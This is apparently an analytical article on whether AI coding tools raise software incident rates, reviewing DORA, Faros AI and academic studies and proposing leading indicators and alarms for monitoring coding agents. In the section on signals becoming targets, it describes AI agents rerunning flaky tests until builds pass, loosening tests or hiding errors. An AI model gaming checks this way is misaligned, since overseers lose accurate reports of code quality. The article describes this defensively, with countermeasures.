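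### An assumption that turned into a finding

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) offers a calculator for the return on spending on AI tools. It has no new data on stability and takes its evidence on instability from the 2025 survey. In its worked example, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. This rise is an assumption, as InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) correctly notes.

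In the example, a company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, each failure takes four hours to repair, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000. Failures rise from 2.5 to 3.36 a year, which adds $344,000 in annual downtime costs. Splitting this increase the same way as the incidents in case B gives $120,000 for the six additional deployments at the old failure rate, $200,000 for the higher failure rate on the original 50 deployments, and $24,000 for the increase in the failure rate on the six additional deployments.

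No company this size could check the assumption. It would need about 130 years of records before the change and another 130 years after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Some readers have nevertheless taken the example for a result and mixed it with figures from elsewhere. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* credits the DORA calculator report with finding that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents nearly 60%. Both numbers come from Faros AI, and neither appears in the DORA report. *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page, similarly credits the 2025 survey with finding a 98% rise in merged pull requests, a 154% rise in their size and a 9% rise in bugs, but Faros AI published these as results of its own 2025 report.

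Saying that "DORA and Faros both found" a tripling of incidents per pull request makes one piece of evidence look like two. Readers will think that DORA's large independent survey has confirmed a number from Faros, a vendor.

### Faros AI's two years of records

Faros AI sells software that gathers data from a company's engineering tools. Its 2026 report covers about two years of this data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, the analysts calculated how much each measure changed between the two quarters with the lowest AI use and the two with the highest.

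| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
| --- | --- |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Deployments per week (about 10% of the data) | −11.7% |

These records come from real systems and don't depend on anyone's memory, which is an advantage over a survey. The firm also reports that the deterioration was just as bad in organisations with strong engineering practices, which contradicts DORA's view that good foundations offer protection.

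The incident figures don't fit together, though. If the same teams had the same number of developers throughout, a 57.9% rise in incidents and a 16.2% rise in pull requests would mean that incidents per pull request rose by

1.579 / 1.162 − 1 ≈ 36%

The report gives 243% for incidents. The same check comes closer to the published figure for bugs. A 54% rise in bugs per developer and a 16.2% rise in pull requests imply 33% more bugs per pull request, and the report gives 28.7%. Something specific to the incident data must explain the gap in the incident figures.

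### Can the incident figures be reconciled?

The simplest possible explanation is a change in headcount, since monthly incidents depend on team size and the pull request figure is per developer, but the number of developers would have had to fall by 60%. Both incident figures can hold for the same teams only if their merged pull requests fell by 54%, even though each developer merged 16% more. If teams grew instead, the implied rise in incidents per pull request would be even smaller than 36%.

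Averaging is a more plausible explanation. The analysts calculated a percentage change for each team. If they then averaged these changes, a few unusual teams could dominate the result. In this invented example, nine teams have similar experiences while a tenth almost stops merging pull requests.

| | Pull requests | Incidents | Incidents per 100 pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of nine teams | 100 to 128 | 10 to 15 | 10 to 11.7 |
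| The tenth team | 100 to 10 | 10 to 24 | 10 to 240 |
| Average of the ten teams' changes | +16% | +59% | about +245% |
| All ten teams added together | +16% | +59% | about +37% |

All three averages are close to the published figures, although incidents per pull request rose by only 17% in nine of the ten teams. The tenth team might have moved its code to a new repository or stopped developing a product it still has to run. Faros AI excluded outliers, which may have removed teams this extreme, but a larger number of milder cases would have a similar effect.

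Averaging percentage changes also exaggerates increases when counts are small. Suppose every team expects three incidents in each half-year and the underlying rate stays the same. By chance, some teams will go from one incident to four, a rise of 300%, while no team can fall by more than 100%. The average change across teams with at least one incident in the first half-year would be about +30%. The firm's data has between five and six developers per team, so small counts are likely, and part of the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents could also be an artefact of this kind.

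The third possibility is that the figures describe different teams, because a company can merge pull requests without connecting its incident tracker to the firm's software. The report includes any measure with data from at least six companies, and it doesn't give the number of teams behind the incident figures. Thousands of teams may have supplied the pull request data and far fewer the incident data. If the incident data came from only about six companies, an ordinary significance test would also overstate the evidence, because teams in the same company share systems and reporting rules. Difference-in-differences has the same weakness when the data cover only a few states.

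A combination of averaging and different subsets seems the most likely explanation, but checking this would require the underlying data. A company can avoid the problem by dividing total incidents across all its teams by total pull requests.

Until someone reconciles the figures, 36% is a more cautious reading than 243%. Pull requests became 51% larger, so at 36% more incidents per pull request, incidents per line changed would have fallen by about 10%. At 243%, they would have more than doubled. Lines of code are a poor measure of exposure, especially with AI tools, but the choice of figure determines whether code quality appears to have improved or worsened. Faros AI says it intends to examine whether larger pull requests account for most of the deterioration.

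The deployment figure is consistent with this. If pull requests rose 16.2% and deployments fell 11.7% in the same teams, the average deployment contained about 32% more pull requests. Batches that much larger would produce case B even if no pull request were riskier than before. Only about a tenth of the data includes deployments, so this is a hypothesis, but it would also explain how DORA's respondents could report both better code and more failed deployments.

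### What else happened in those two years

AI use grew through most of the period, so a team's two quarters of lowest use will usually be near the beginning and its two quarters of highest use near the end. This makes the comparison close to a simple before-and-after study, with no control group of teams that went without AI. It can't separate the effect of the tools from the effects of everything else that changed over those two years.

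If the low quarters are the first two and the high quarters the last two, their midpoints are 18 months apart. Growth of 2.6% a month in recorded incidents, for any reason, would then be enough to produce the whole 57.9% increase. A growing company adds customers and services, which bring more incidents. Better monitoring or automated tickets would also increase the number recorded.

Companies also adapt as the volume of changes grows. Spotify, for example, revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ. Such measures probably reduce incidents, so a before-and-after comparison could understate the harm as well as overstate it.

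Faros AI expressed each measure relative to the company's own level, which stops a company with many incidents from dominating the results but doesn't remove a trend that all companies share. A better analysis of the same data would compare, in each quarter, teams whose AI use had already risen with teams in the same company whose use had not. Faros AI could probably do this because it has the dates and the teams.

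The results also depend heavily on which companies are in the data. In the firm's 2025 report, merged pull requests per developer rose 98% with AI use, and bugs per developer rose 9%. In its 2026 report, the increases were 16.2% and 54%. The firm warns that the two datasets differ in size, period and composition, but it still calls the change in bugs "a concerning acceleration".

The report's publisher has a commercial interest in alarming results, because its product offers two things the report recommends, better visibility into engineering data and stricter control of what AI tools may do. This makes it important to know how many teams each number is based on, but it doesn't justify dismissing the numbers. The report is candid in other places, such as where it gives three possible explanations for a large rise in deleted code.

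### Open-source projects before and after the first AI chat

A July 2026 study of open-source GitHub projects by Fang and colleagues had a more reassuring result. They found saved conversations between developers and AI tools in 1,356 projects and treated the earliest conversation in each as the date of adoption. Their main before-and-after analysis uses the 608 projects that were already public on that date. A second uses 114 of these that were older and had more contributors. Both are interrupted time series that adjust for each project's age and its usual level of the outcome being measured.

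They found no clear, lasting decline in quality:

- The average share of automated checks that failed went from 29.1% to 27.4%.
- The share of commits that touched tests went from 5.2% to 6.0%.
- Issues labelled as bugs stayed rare, at an average of 0.2 per project before adoption and 0.1 after.

The share of commits that fix bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, but Fang and colleagues attribute this to a fall in total commits, from 19.2 a month to 7.7. When they modelled the trend, the immediate rise in bug-fix commits was 13.3% and not statistically significant.

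Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1.8 bug fixes a month before adoption and 1.3 after, so fixing declined, but other work declined much more. For every ten other commits, there was about one bug fix before adoption and two after. This could mean the newer code needed more repair, or that projects move from building to maintenance as they age. Some of the fixes will also have repaired code written before adoption.

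The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. About 90% of the projects began in 2025 or later, and the average project had 1.4 active contributors before adoption. The saved conversations come from a logging tool that developers may have installed months after they began using AI, so the "before" period may already contain AI-written code. The "after" period may contain little of it. The share of commits that included saved conversations fell from 32.8% in the first month to 4.4% by the twelfth. Developers may have stopped saving their conversations, but if the decline reflects actual use, then even AI-written commits that needed fixing twice as often as others would raise the overall rate by only 4.4% by the twelfth month.

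Issues took longer to resolve after adoption, an average of 29.4 days, up from 10.5. This might matter to users, but it is weak evidence of how often the software failed. The study has no data on production incidents, and many of the projects probably don't run a service that could go down.

### Cursor and the accumulation of warnings

*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is a difference-in-differences study of Cursor. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, development sped up briefly, while the code became more complex and drew more warnings from static analysis (an automatic search for suspicious patterns in code without running it), and both increases lasted.

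The comparison group makes this a stronger design than a before-and-after study, but projects that adopted Cursor may still have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed, such as a plan to build something large. Warnings are also a less direct measure of reliability than incidents, because most warnings never cause a failure. A growing project will collect more warnings even if its code is no worse, so the number of warnings has to be compared with the amount of code.

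A 2026 study by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu found something similar for autonomous agents. Fang and colleagues report that the speed gains came early and mainly in projects that had not used AI tools before, while warnings and complexity again stayed higher. Fang and colleagues also cite work by Popescu and colleagues, who linked agents' contributions to more rewriting of code after it was merged.

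These results don't necessarily contradict the finding of no lasting decline, because a program can pass all its tests and still be complicated and full of warnings. The disagreement is about whether such code causes more failures later. Answering that would require at least a year of incident data from the same projects, which none of these studies has.

### A randomised trial of maintainability

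If AI tools made code harder to understand, later changes to it would take longer and might break more. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested the first half of this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The experiment had two phases:

1. Participants added a feature to a web application written in Java, some with an AI assistant and some without.
2. New participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

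In the first phase, the typical participant with AI finished 30.7% faster. The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI. The researchers measured quality partly with an automatic score from 1 to 10, which falls for each of more than 25 patterns known to make code hard to read. Their Bayesian analysis suggested that any benefit to the second group from the earlier use of AI was small at most and highly uncertain.

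Random assignment in the second phase rules out the possibility, present in every other study here, that the people who received AI-written code were different to begin with. The people who wrote the code may still have differed. The researchers call their first-phase results observational, and more experienced developers may have been more or less likely to work with AI.

The trial's scope is a bigger limitation for a company worried about reliability. It covered a single feature in one small application, and nobody ran the result in production. It took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common. Borg and colleagues also note that it didn't address the risks that developers using AI may write too much code or stop thinking through what they ship. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the quality score, although a finding of no difference seems unlikely to help sales.

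In a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, roughly 100 participants finished programming tasks 42.3% faster with GitHub's Copilot assistant, and their code had fewer bugs. But the tasks were small algorithmic exercises in Python, whose answers are easy to check.

### Why the results differ

The most worrying findings come from studies of organisations, and the most reassuring come from studies of individual developers. DORA and Faros AI studied teams whose members review each other's changes and deploy to shared systems. In the maintainability trial, each developer worked alone on one program. Most of the open-source projects had a single active contributor, so there was no review queue for AI to overload and little chance of conflicting changes.

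Faros AI reports that median review time for pull requests rose more than fivefold, and that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. These findings fit the idea that the main danger comes from the volume and size of changes more than from the quality of each line. If so, smaller releases and more testing would remove much of the harm.

There are two good reasons to doubt this. First, the Cursor study found persistent changes in the code itself. Second, organisations differ from solo projects in many other ways. For example, they have incident trackers, so researchers are more likely to find a rise in incidents there, whatever its cause.

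The effect of AI coding tools on reliability may also be changing. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that success rates for builds of the main version of the code had recovered by August from a five-year low. Faros AI finished its analysis in March, when agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in its data. Findings about people who closely supervise an assistant may not apply well to a company whose agents open most of the pull requests.

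### Surveys that ask whether it ever happened

Vendors of monitoring and code-review tools also survey engineers about AI and incidents. Some of their most quotable results, including the NeuBird AI survey's figure for incidents without an alert, are the share of people who have *ever* experienced a certain kind of failure. These percentages are not rates, because they don't count the number of incidents or the number of changes that could have caused one.

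Suppose a survey asks companies whether an AI-written change caused an incident in the past year. The invented company now makes about 41,600 deployments a year. Even if AI wrote only 1% of them and they failed at the usual 2% rate, the company would have about eight such incidents and would almost certainly answer yes. A company with 20 deployments a week and the same AI share and failure rate would have only a 19% chance of answering yes.

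The answer therefore depends mostly on a company's size and how much it uses AI. If the question doesn't specify a time period, the percentage will tend to rise every year, even if AI tools get safer. Surveys like these can help a company decide which kinds of failure to look for, but not whether its failure rate is a cause for concern.

### Trying the published figures on one company

A company can use the published effects to decide what size of shift its alarms should catch. The next table applies four of them to the invented company at 800 deployments a week, where a failure rate of 2% gives 16 incidents a week. It treats each figure as a relative rise in the change failure rate, although only DORA's figure, an assumed rise from 5% to 6%, is one. The last column uses the earlier CUSUM with a threshold of 16.

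| Published figure | Failure rate | Incidents a week | Average wait for a signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA's 2024 estimate, 7.2% | 2.14% | about 17 | about 2 years |
| DORA's assumption, 20% | 2.4% | about 19 | about 15 weeks |
| Faros AI's figures reconciled, 36% | 2.7% | about 22 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Faros AI's published ratio, 243% | 6.9% | about 55 | 1 week |

If AI tools tripled the risk of each change, the company would have about 55 incidents in the first full week, far beyond any limit on its control charts. It could rule out an effect this large from its own records almost immediately, provided that staff were still recording incidents. The 2024 estimate is so small that nobody could confirm or refute it with one company's data in a useful time.

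A range of roughly 20% to 40% lies between these and is uncertain but reasonable to plan for. A CUSUM tuned to a 30% rise suits this range well. The published studies don't support a much more precise estimate, and none of them combines recorded production incidents with a credible comparison group.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Finding | Main threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA, 2024 and 2025 | Surveys, the second with nearly 5,000 people | Failed deployments and rework, as respondents recall them | More instability with more AI use in both years | Self-reports from a single point in time |
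| Faros AI, 2026 | Each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use | Recorded production incidents | 57.9% more a month and 242.7% more per pull request | Calendar time, and figures that don't fit together |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Interrupted time series, 608 open-source projects | Bug fixes, tests and automated checks | No clear lasting decline | Very small projects, uncertain adoption dates |
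| He and colleagues, 2025 | Difference-in-differences, open-source projects adopting Cursor | Static-analysis warnings and complexity | Lasting increase in both | Warnings may not lead to failures |
| Borg and colleagues, 2025 | Two-phase experiment with a randomised second phase, 151 participants | Time to extend the code, and its quality | No significant difference | One small program, before agents |
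| Vendor surveys | Questionnaires | Whether a failure ever happened | Often a high percentage | Not a rate |

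## Signals that move before incidents do

A company can't learn from published studies what AI tools will do to its own systems, so it has to rely on its own records. Incident counts are slow to show a change, and even a well-tuned CUSUM takes six or seven weeks to detect case B. A leading indicator is a measure that the company expects to move before its incident rate does. Engineers undo, repair and block many more changes than ever cause an incident, and counting those events can give an earlier warning.

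### Why common events give earlier warning

Suppose that every week at the invented company, tests and alerts catch 80 faults in merged code before any user notices. These near misses are five times as common as incidents in case A, which number 16 a week. If both rise by 30%, a week of near misses contains five times as much evidence of the shift. In the formula for the limit on detection delay, incidents supply 0.657 units of information a week, while near misses supply

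104 × ln(104/80) − (104 − 80) ≈ 3.29

With one false alarm every 200 weeks, the delay falls from about 8 weeks to about 1.6.

The advantage of counting common events shrinks quickly if they rise less than incidents do. Information grows with roughly the square of the rise, so near misses that rose by only 13% would take as long to detect as incidents that rose by 30%. Common events also tend to cluster. One broken commit can make every later build fail until someone repairs it, so thirty failed builds may be little more than one piece of evidence. If clustering raises the variance of a series to five times the Poisson level, it cancels a fivefold advantage in numbers.

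Other signals are early because they come sooner on the path from an edit to an incident. A build fails before anyone deploys the change, while a faulty change that is deployed can run for weeks before it causes an incident.

### Seven candidates

The lead times in this table are rough expectations, which a company would have to check against its own records.

| Signal | What it measures | Likely lead over incident counts |
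| --- | --- | --- |
| Merges without review | Changes that joined the shared code without a person's approval | Weeks |
| Review waiting time | How long a change waits for a reviewer | Weeks to months |
| Failed builds on the main branch | Automated builds or tests that fail on the shared code | Days for one fault, weeks for a trend |
| Near misses | Faults caught after merging but before they do harm | Weeks for a trend |
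| Rollbacks | Releases that engineers undo | Hours for one fault, weeks for a trend |
| Urgent fixes | Unplanned releases that repair a recent change | Little for one fault, weeks for a trend |
| Error budget use | Failed requests as a share of what the service target allows | Minutes for a large failure, days for a slow one |

Rollbacks and urgent fixes are the signals closest to incidents, and the company's release system already logs them. But the number of rollbacks depends on engineers' decisions as well as on faults, so it will rise if the company makes rollbacks easier. Engineers with AI tools may also ask an agent for a quick repair instead of restoring the old version. Counting rollbacks and urgent fixes together keeps that shift from looking like a change in reliability. Neither gives much warning of old defects, such as the one in a July update that brought down Microsoft's email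 service in November.

AI tools put particular pressure on reviews. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, covers a JetBrains report in which teams described this pressure along with concerns about reliability. Waiting time follows from the length of the queue by Little's Law, which Confident Commit applies to unfinished software work:

average time in the system = average number of items in it / number finished per week

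The invented company now merges about 3,200 pull requests a week. If 1,600 are waiting for review, the average wait is half a week. If the queue doubles and reviewers keep the same pace, the wait becomes a week. Queue length is a better early signal than the average wait of completed reviews, which leaves out changes still waiting.

Shorter review waits can be a bad sign, because a team that stops reading carefully clears its queue fast. A company should therefore track waiting times alongside unreviewed merges and approvals given within seconds of the request. At Spotify, unreviewed merges would be largely automated maintenance, much of it harmless, so a company should count only those that change services where a failure would matter.

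Near-miss counts depend on someone recording each event, so they can rise because reporting has improved, as with the FAA's operational errors. Some precursors are easier to measure. After one outage, GitHub (2026) planned closer monitoring of the overload that had preceded it. Such monitoring is worth having, but it mainly guards against a repeat of the same failure.

### Spending the error budget

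An error budget is the amount of failure that a service target allows. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of total outage. If the company's average incident lasts 20 minutes and makes 3% of requests fail, it uses as much of the budget as 0.6 minutes of total outage.

| | Before AI tools | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
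| Incidents in 30 days | 43 | 69 | 89 |
| Equivalent minutes of total outage | 26 | 41 | 53 |
| Share of the budget used | 60% | 95% | 124% |

In case B the budget runs out on about day 24. A company can spot the problem sooner by watching the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the allowed one. If 1.44% of requests are failing, the burn rate is 14.4 and a single hour uses 2% of the month's budget, which justifies paging an engineer. If 0.3% of requests fail for a whole day, nobody may open an incident record, but the day uses 10% of the budget.

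The measure's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to declare an incident. It is less useful for judging AI tools, because the budget combines failures from every cause and doesn't show whether they rose because teams made more changes or because each change was riskier. It also varies widely from month to month, since a single total outage of half an hour uses 69% of the budget. Wrong answers don't count against the budget if the system returns them promptly.

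### A fall and recovery in build success

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies and publishes how often they succeed on the main branch, the shared version of the code. The success rate was fairly stable for years. CircleCI (2020) gives a median of 80%, CircleCI (2024) an average of 82.5%, and DEVOPSdigest's *Git Shipping Faster* an average of 82.15% in 2025. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) then put it at 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years. Schmitt's *5 takeaways from the State of Software Delivery Q2 Pulse report* (2026) gives the next figure, 76.7%. CircleCI's Confident Commit newsletter describes the rate as recovered in the August data but gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether the rate is back to its earlier level.

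About 18% of main-branch builds failed before the success rate dropped, 29% at its low point and 23% at the next measurement. By then, roughly half of the increase in failures had reversed.

CircleCI publishes this series months after the builds run, which matters to anyone using it as a warning. Schmitt labels 70.8% as the first-quarter result, and CircleCI (2026) announced it on 18 February, but the builds ran in September 2025. The builds behind the 76.7% figure ran in March 2026, and CircleCI published that figure in July. A company that read about the fall in February was looking at builds almost five months old, and data from the following month showed the recovery. CircleCI also changed its method between the two reports. It lowered the minimum number of runs for a workflow (an automated sequence of build and test steps) from five to four, and began classifying branches by their status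 when the build ran. These changes probably explain little of the six-point rise, but they rule out an exact comparison.

A temporary disruption would produce this pattern. AI tools may have sent teams more code than their tests and habits could handle, until the teams adapted and the tools improved. If so, a company that has just adopted AI should expect some bad months and shouldn't extrapolate from them. But part of the recovery may have come from teams changing when and where they run checks. CircleCI advises teams to move checks that needn't block a merge into separate scheduled runs, and to catch routine failures before the code reaches its service. Either change can raise the success rate even if developers make just as many mistakes.

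A recovery in builds does not mean that production has recovered, because faults that slipped through during the bad months may still cause an outage under the right conditions. A failed build usually stops a fault before it reaches users, and CircleCI notes that such failures "aren't always negative". A company that writes better tests will see more failed builds and fewer incidents. Builds can also fail for reasons outside the code. CircleCI reported that a fault at GitHub on 20 July 2026 made some customers' builds fail or get stuck for 83 minutes.

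The same CircleCI report claims that fewer than one team in 20 can absorb the extra code from AI without slowing down. Runs on the main branch grew by 26% among the top 5% of teams and fell by 7% for the median team. Bowley's *More code, less delivery* doubts this conclusion because the summary data shows the top group's pipelines taking six seconds on average. It is hard to think of a useful build or test that finishes that fast. Bowley also points out that the figures count pipeline runs, not deployments, and that one team with over 130,000 runs a day could distort any aggregate.

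The six seconds may reflect how CircleCI ranks teams. CircleCI's *Benchmark against real-world data* lists a separate top-5% value for each measure, including a duration of seven seconds. If CircleCI ranks teams separately on each measure, the teams with the shortest pipelines may not be the ones that run them most often. The short duration would then be no reason to suspect that the most productive teams test almost nothing. The "top 5%" would also not be a single group of teams whose habits others could copy.

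Bowley's worry about aggregates seems justified, since the busiest team's 135,888 daily runs are about 13% of the whole dataset's daily average. Gallaba (2022) also found that build activity on CircleCI was highly concentrated, with Gini coefficients of 95% for build runs and 98% for resource use (100% would mean that one customer accounted for all of it). A company should therefore compare itself with the median team and ignore average growth, which was 59% when the median team's was 4%.

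### Testing a signal on past records

Before relying on a signal, the company should find out whether it would have predicted past incidents. For each team, it compares the signal in one four-week period with the team's incidents in the next. Teams with high values may have more incidents simply because they look after older systems. The more useful test is whether a team's incidents go up after its own signal rises above the usual level. A Poisson regression can check this:

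log(expected incidents next period) = team term + period term + b × signal now + log(deployments next period)

The team term removes lasting differences between teams, and the period term removes changes that affect the whole company. If b is clearly above zero, the signal contains some information. It should also predict better than the team's recent incident count on months left out of the model fit. The analyst has to choose the lag in advance, because trying seven signals at four lags gives 28 combinations, and one or two of them will pass a 5% test by luck.

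A good signal can look useless when both the signal and the incident counts are noisy. Companies that build AI products have a similar problem with offline evaluations, which are quick tests on a fixed set of sample prompts. They want to know whether a better score predicts a better result in an A/B test, where a random group of real users gets the new version. Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* describes an example from work at Spotify in which the evaluation seems to explain 24% of the variation in online results, although the true figure is 60%.

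The paper behind it, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), gives the calculation. Of the variation in measured evaluation scores, 80% is real and the rest is noise. For the online results, 50% is real. The apparent link is the true one multiplied by both shares:

60% × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24%

The 60% is an assumption in an invented example about a customer-support agent, not a finding about Spotify's products, but the arithmetic also applies to incidents. Before AI tools, an average team at the invented company has five incidents in four weeks, with a chance variance of five. If the team's true risk varies by 20%, that adds a variance of only one, so a sixth of the total variation reflects true risk. For a signal with 25 events in four weeks, the share is half. An indicator that explained 60% of the variation in risk would therefore appear to explain only 5% of the variation in incident counts,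 and most analysts would discard it. Using quarterly totals raises the apparent figure to about 18%.

Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise from the measured variation. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true figure of 50%, and equal amounts of noise and signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 37 percentage points too low. The corrected estimate averaged 3 points too high, but its typical error was still 17 points. A company with eight teams can expect a wide range of plausible answers.

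Combining unlike groups can also create a link where there is none. Schultzberg constructs two types of change for which the evaluation predicts nothing, yet together they give a figure of 81% because one type has higher average values on both measures. Combining payment services with internal tools could similarly lead a team to conclude, wrongly, that rollbacks predict incidents.

A signal can predict an outcome poorly for reasons other than noise. Schultzberg also tested 183 real headline changes from the website Upworthy, using an AI model to rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The measurements were precise, but even after correcting for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks. A headline's clarity apparently has little to do with whether it tempts people to click, and passing builds may be a similarly weak sign that a service is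 reliable.

### Whether the link survives AI adoption

A signal that worked for years can fail when AI starts writing code, because tests and reviewers may be worse at catching AI's mistakes. Suppose that before AI tools, the invented company's merged code contains 60 faults a week, and the company catches 50 of them. After the tools arrive, deployments rise from 500 to 800 a week and faults rise in proportion, to 96. Some of these faults are harder to spot, so the share caught falls from 83% to 78%.

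| | Before AI tools | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults in merged code | 60 | 96 |
| Caught in time (near misses) | 50 | about 75 |
| Missed (incidents) | 10 | about 21 |
| Near misses per 100 deployments | 10 | 9.4 |
| Incidents per 100 deployments | 2 | 2.6 |

The failure rate has risen to case B's 2.6%, but near misses per deployment have fallen by 6%, so a manager who watched only near misses would report an improvement. Schultzberg gives a similar example for offline evaluations. If the AI model that grades the answers is three percentage points less likely to mark a good answer from the new version as good, a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25, and running more tests only makes that wrong result more precise.

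To check for this, the company fits the relation on data from before adoption, keeps it fixed, and uses it to forecast incidents afterwards. If incidents consistently exceed the forecast, the signal has lost some of its value. But this check depends on the same rare incidents, so distinguishing 21 incidents a week from a forecast of 15 or 16 takes almost as long as detecting case B directly. During the first months, the company therefore has to assume, without having tested it, that the relation still holds, whether or not a leading indicator raises an alarm.

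The company can get an earlier answer by planting known faults in a test copy of the system and measuring what share its tests and reviewers catch. The faults should include mistakes typical of AI-written code.

### When a signal becomes a target

People who have to improve a metric often find a way to do it without improving what it measures. Suppose a manager asks for a 90% success rate on the main branch, the level CircleCI recommends. The team can fix its code, but it can also delete unreliable tests, make them optional or run them somewhere else.

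The merge efficiency ratio, a new measure proposed by CircleCI, has the same weakness. It divides the number of automated runs on feature branches (the separate copies on which developers prepare changes) by the number of runs on the main branch. The median is 3.9, while the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs average 1.3. A low ratio may well indicate small, tidy changes, but a team told to lower it could do so in a day by merging changes without testing them first.

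AI agents make the problem worse because they can keep trying until a build passes. Suppose a timing fault makes one test fail 70% of the time. An engineer who reruns it once has a 51% chance of seeing it pass at least once. An agent that tries up to ten times has a 97% chance. The fault is still there, but the success rate after retries looks excellent. The agent may also loosen the test or make the program hide its error.

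Counting only the first build attempt keeps retries from hiding failures. The company can also keep a set of tests that neither the agent nor the author of a change may edit, and check the agent's action log to see how it got the build to pass. The signals should stay out of performance reviews and team rankings, since an engineer whose bonus depends on few rollbacks will hesitate to roll back a change.

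If a company holds back every change that shows a warning sign, it never learns how many would have failed, so it can't tell whether the sign is reliable. For AI products, Schultzberg recommends continuing to send a random share of changes to an A/B test even when the evaluation alone would have been enough to decide. A company could similarly release a few of its mildly suspicious changes, chosen at random, to 1% of users, ready to roll them back, and hold the rest.

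### A small set to watch

Four signals are enough for the invented company:

| Signal | How to count it | First response to an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollbacks plus urgent fixes | Per planned deployment, on a weekly CUSUM | Read the last fortnight's cases |
| Breaks of the main branch | First attempts only, on a fixed set of tests, counting each break once | Check the size and source of recent changes |
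| Unreviewed merges to important services | Weekly share, with the length of the review queue beside it | Add reviewers or slow down merging |
| Error budget use | Burn rate by the hour and total over 30 days | Page an engineer, or postpone risky releases if the budget is nearly gone |

Near misses are worth discussing in team meetings, but the number recorded depends too much on who is recording to be used as an alarm. If the company sets each of the four signals to give a false alarm every 200 weeks, it will get about one false alarm a year across all four.

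None of these alarms justifies taking the tools away. In Schultzberg's example, the evaluation could settle only a fifth of changes, even with a true link of 60% and a 10% tolerance for wrong decisions. The rest still needed an A/B test. The company should repeat the comparison with incidents every year and drop any signal that no longer predicts them.

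## Monitoring agents that change or run production systems

The alarms described so far work best when changes arrive at a fairly steady pace and mostly fail for separate reasons. Agents that write, deploy or operate software make both conditions less likely to hold. A team can start hundreds of agents in an afternoon, and if they all run on one model, they may all make the same mistake. The supplier can replace that model overnight. Agents may also write the tests, fixes and incident records that people would use to judge them.

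### When volume jumps within days

Spotify reports that its latest Java migration across its backend services took three days. Such migrations used to take hundreds of teams weeks or months. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* reports that automation has produced around half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. Spotify gives no failure rate for these automated changes, so its figures show that a company can make changes at this volume, but not how safe the changes are.

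A burst of low-risk changes can erase the evidence accumulated in a chart that adjusts for volume. Suppose agents at the invented company add 2,000 small maintenance changes to the usual 800 deployments in one week, and only two of the added changes cause an incident. The reference value of the weekly CUSUM is 2.3% of deployments, so it rises from 18.4 to 64.4. Even if the usual 800 deployments were as risky as in case B, the week would have only about 23 incidents, and the running total would fall to zero. The company should therefore give bulk maintenance its own expected failure rate or its own chart.

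### One mistake made a hundred times

Suppose that agents now make 500 of the company's 800 weekly deployments, in a batch of 100 each working day, and that 2% of them fail. If the failures were independent, a batch would have two failures on average, with a variance of 1.96. When the tasks in a batch tend to fail together, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of tasks and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same formula for correlated ratings. With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the variance is about six times what independence implies. For estimating the failure rate, the batch is worth only 17 independent tasks. However large the batch gets, it can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or 20.

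Even a correlation as small as 0.05 can come from a pattern that most engineers would notice. It would arise if 19 batches out of 20 had a failure rate of 1.3% and the twentieth had a rate of 16%, perhaps because of a misleading instruction. If failures were independent, about one batch in 250 would have seven or more. With this pattern, about one in 20 does, or roughly one a month. Each such batch has a fault that someone should fix, but it doesn't show that the agents have become less reliable since last month.

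With five such batches and 300 changes by people each week, weekly incidents have a variance of about 64, four times the Poisson value. To keep false alarms at the same frequency, the company has to raise the CUSUM threshold on the weekly incident chart from 16 to about 55, which lengthens the average detection delay in case B from 7 weeks to about 21.

The company can estimate ρ from its own records by comparing the variance of failures across past batches with the variance it would expect if failures were independent. It needs at least several dozen batches, because a few bad batches largely determine the estimate.

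### Does using different agents help?

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests. The researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

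Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in different languages. When two programs from different agents both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs more than half the time.

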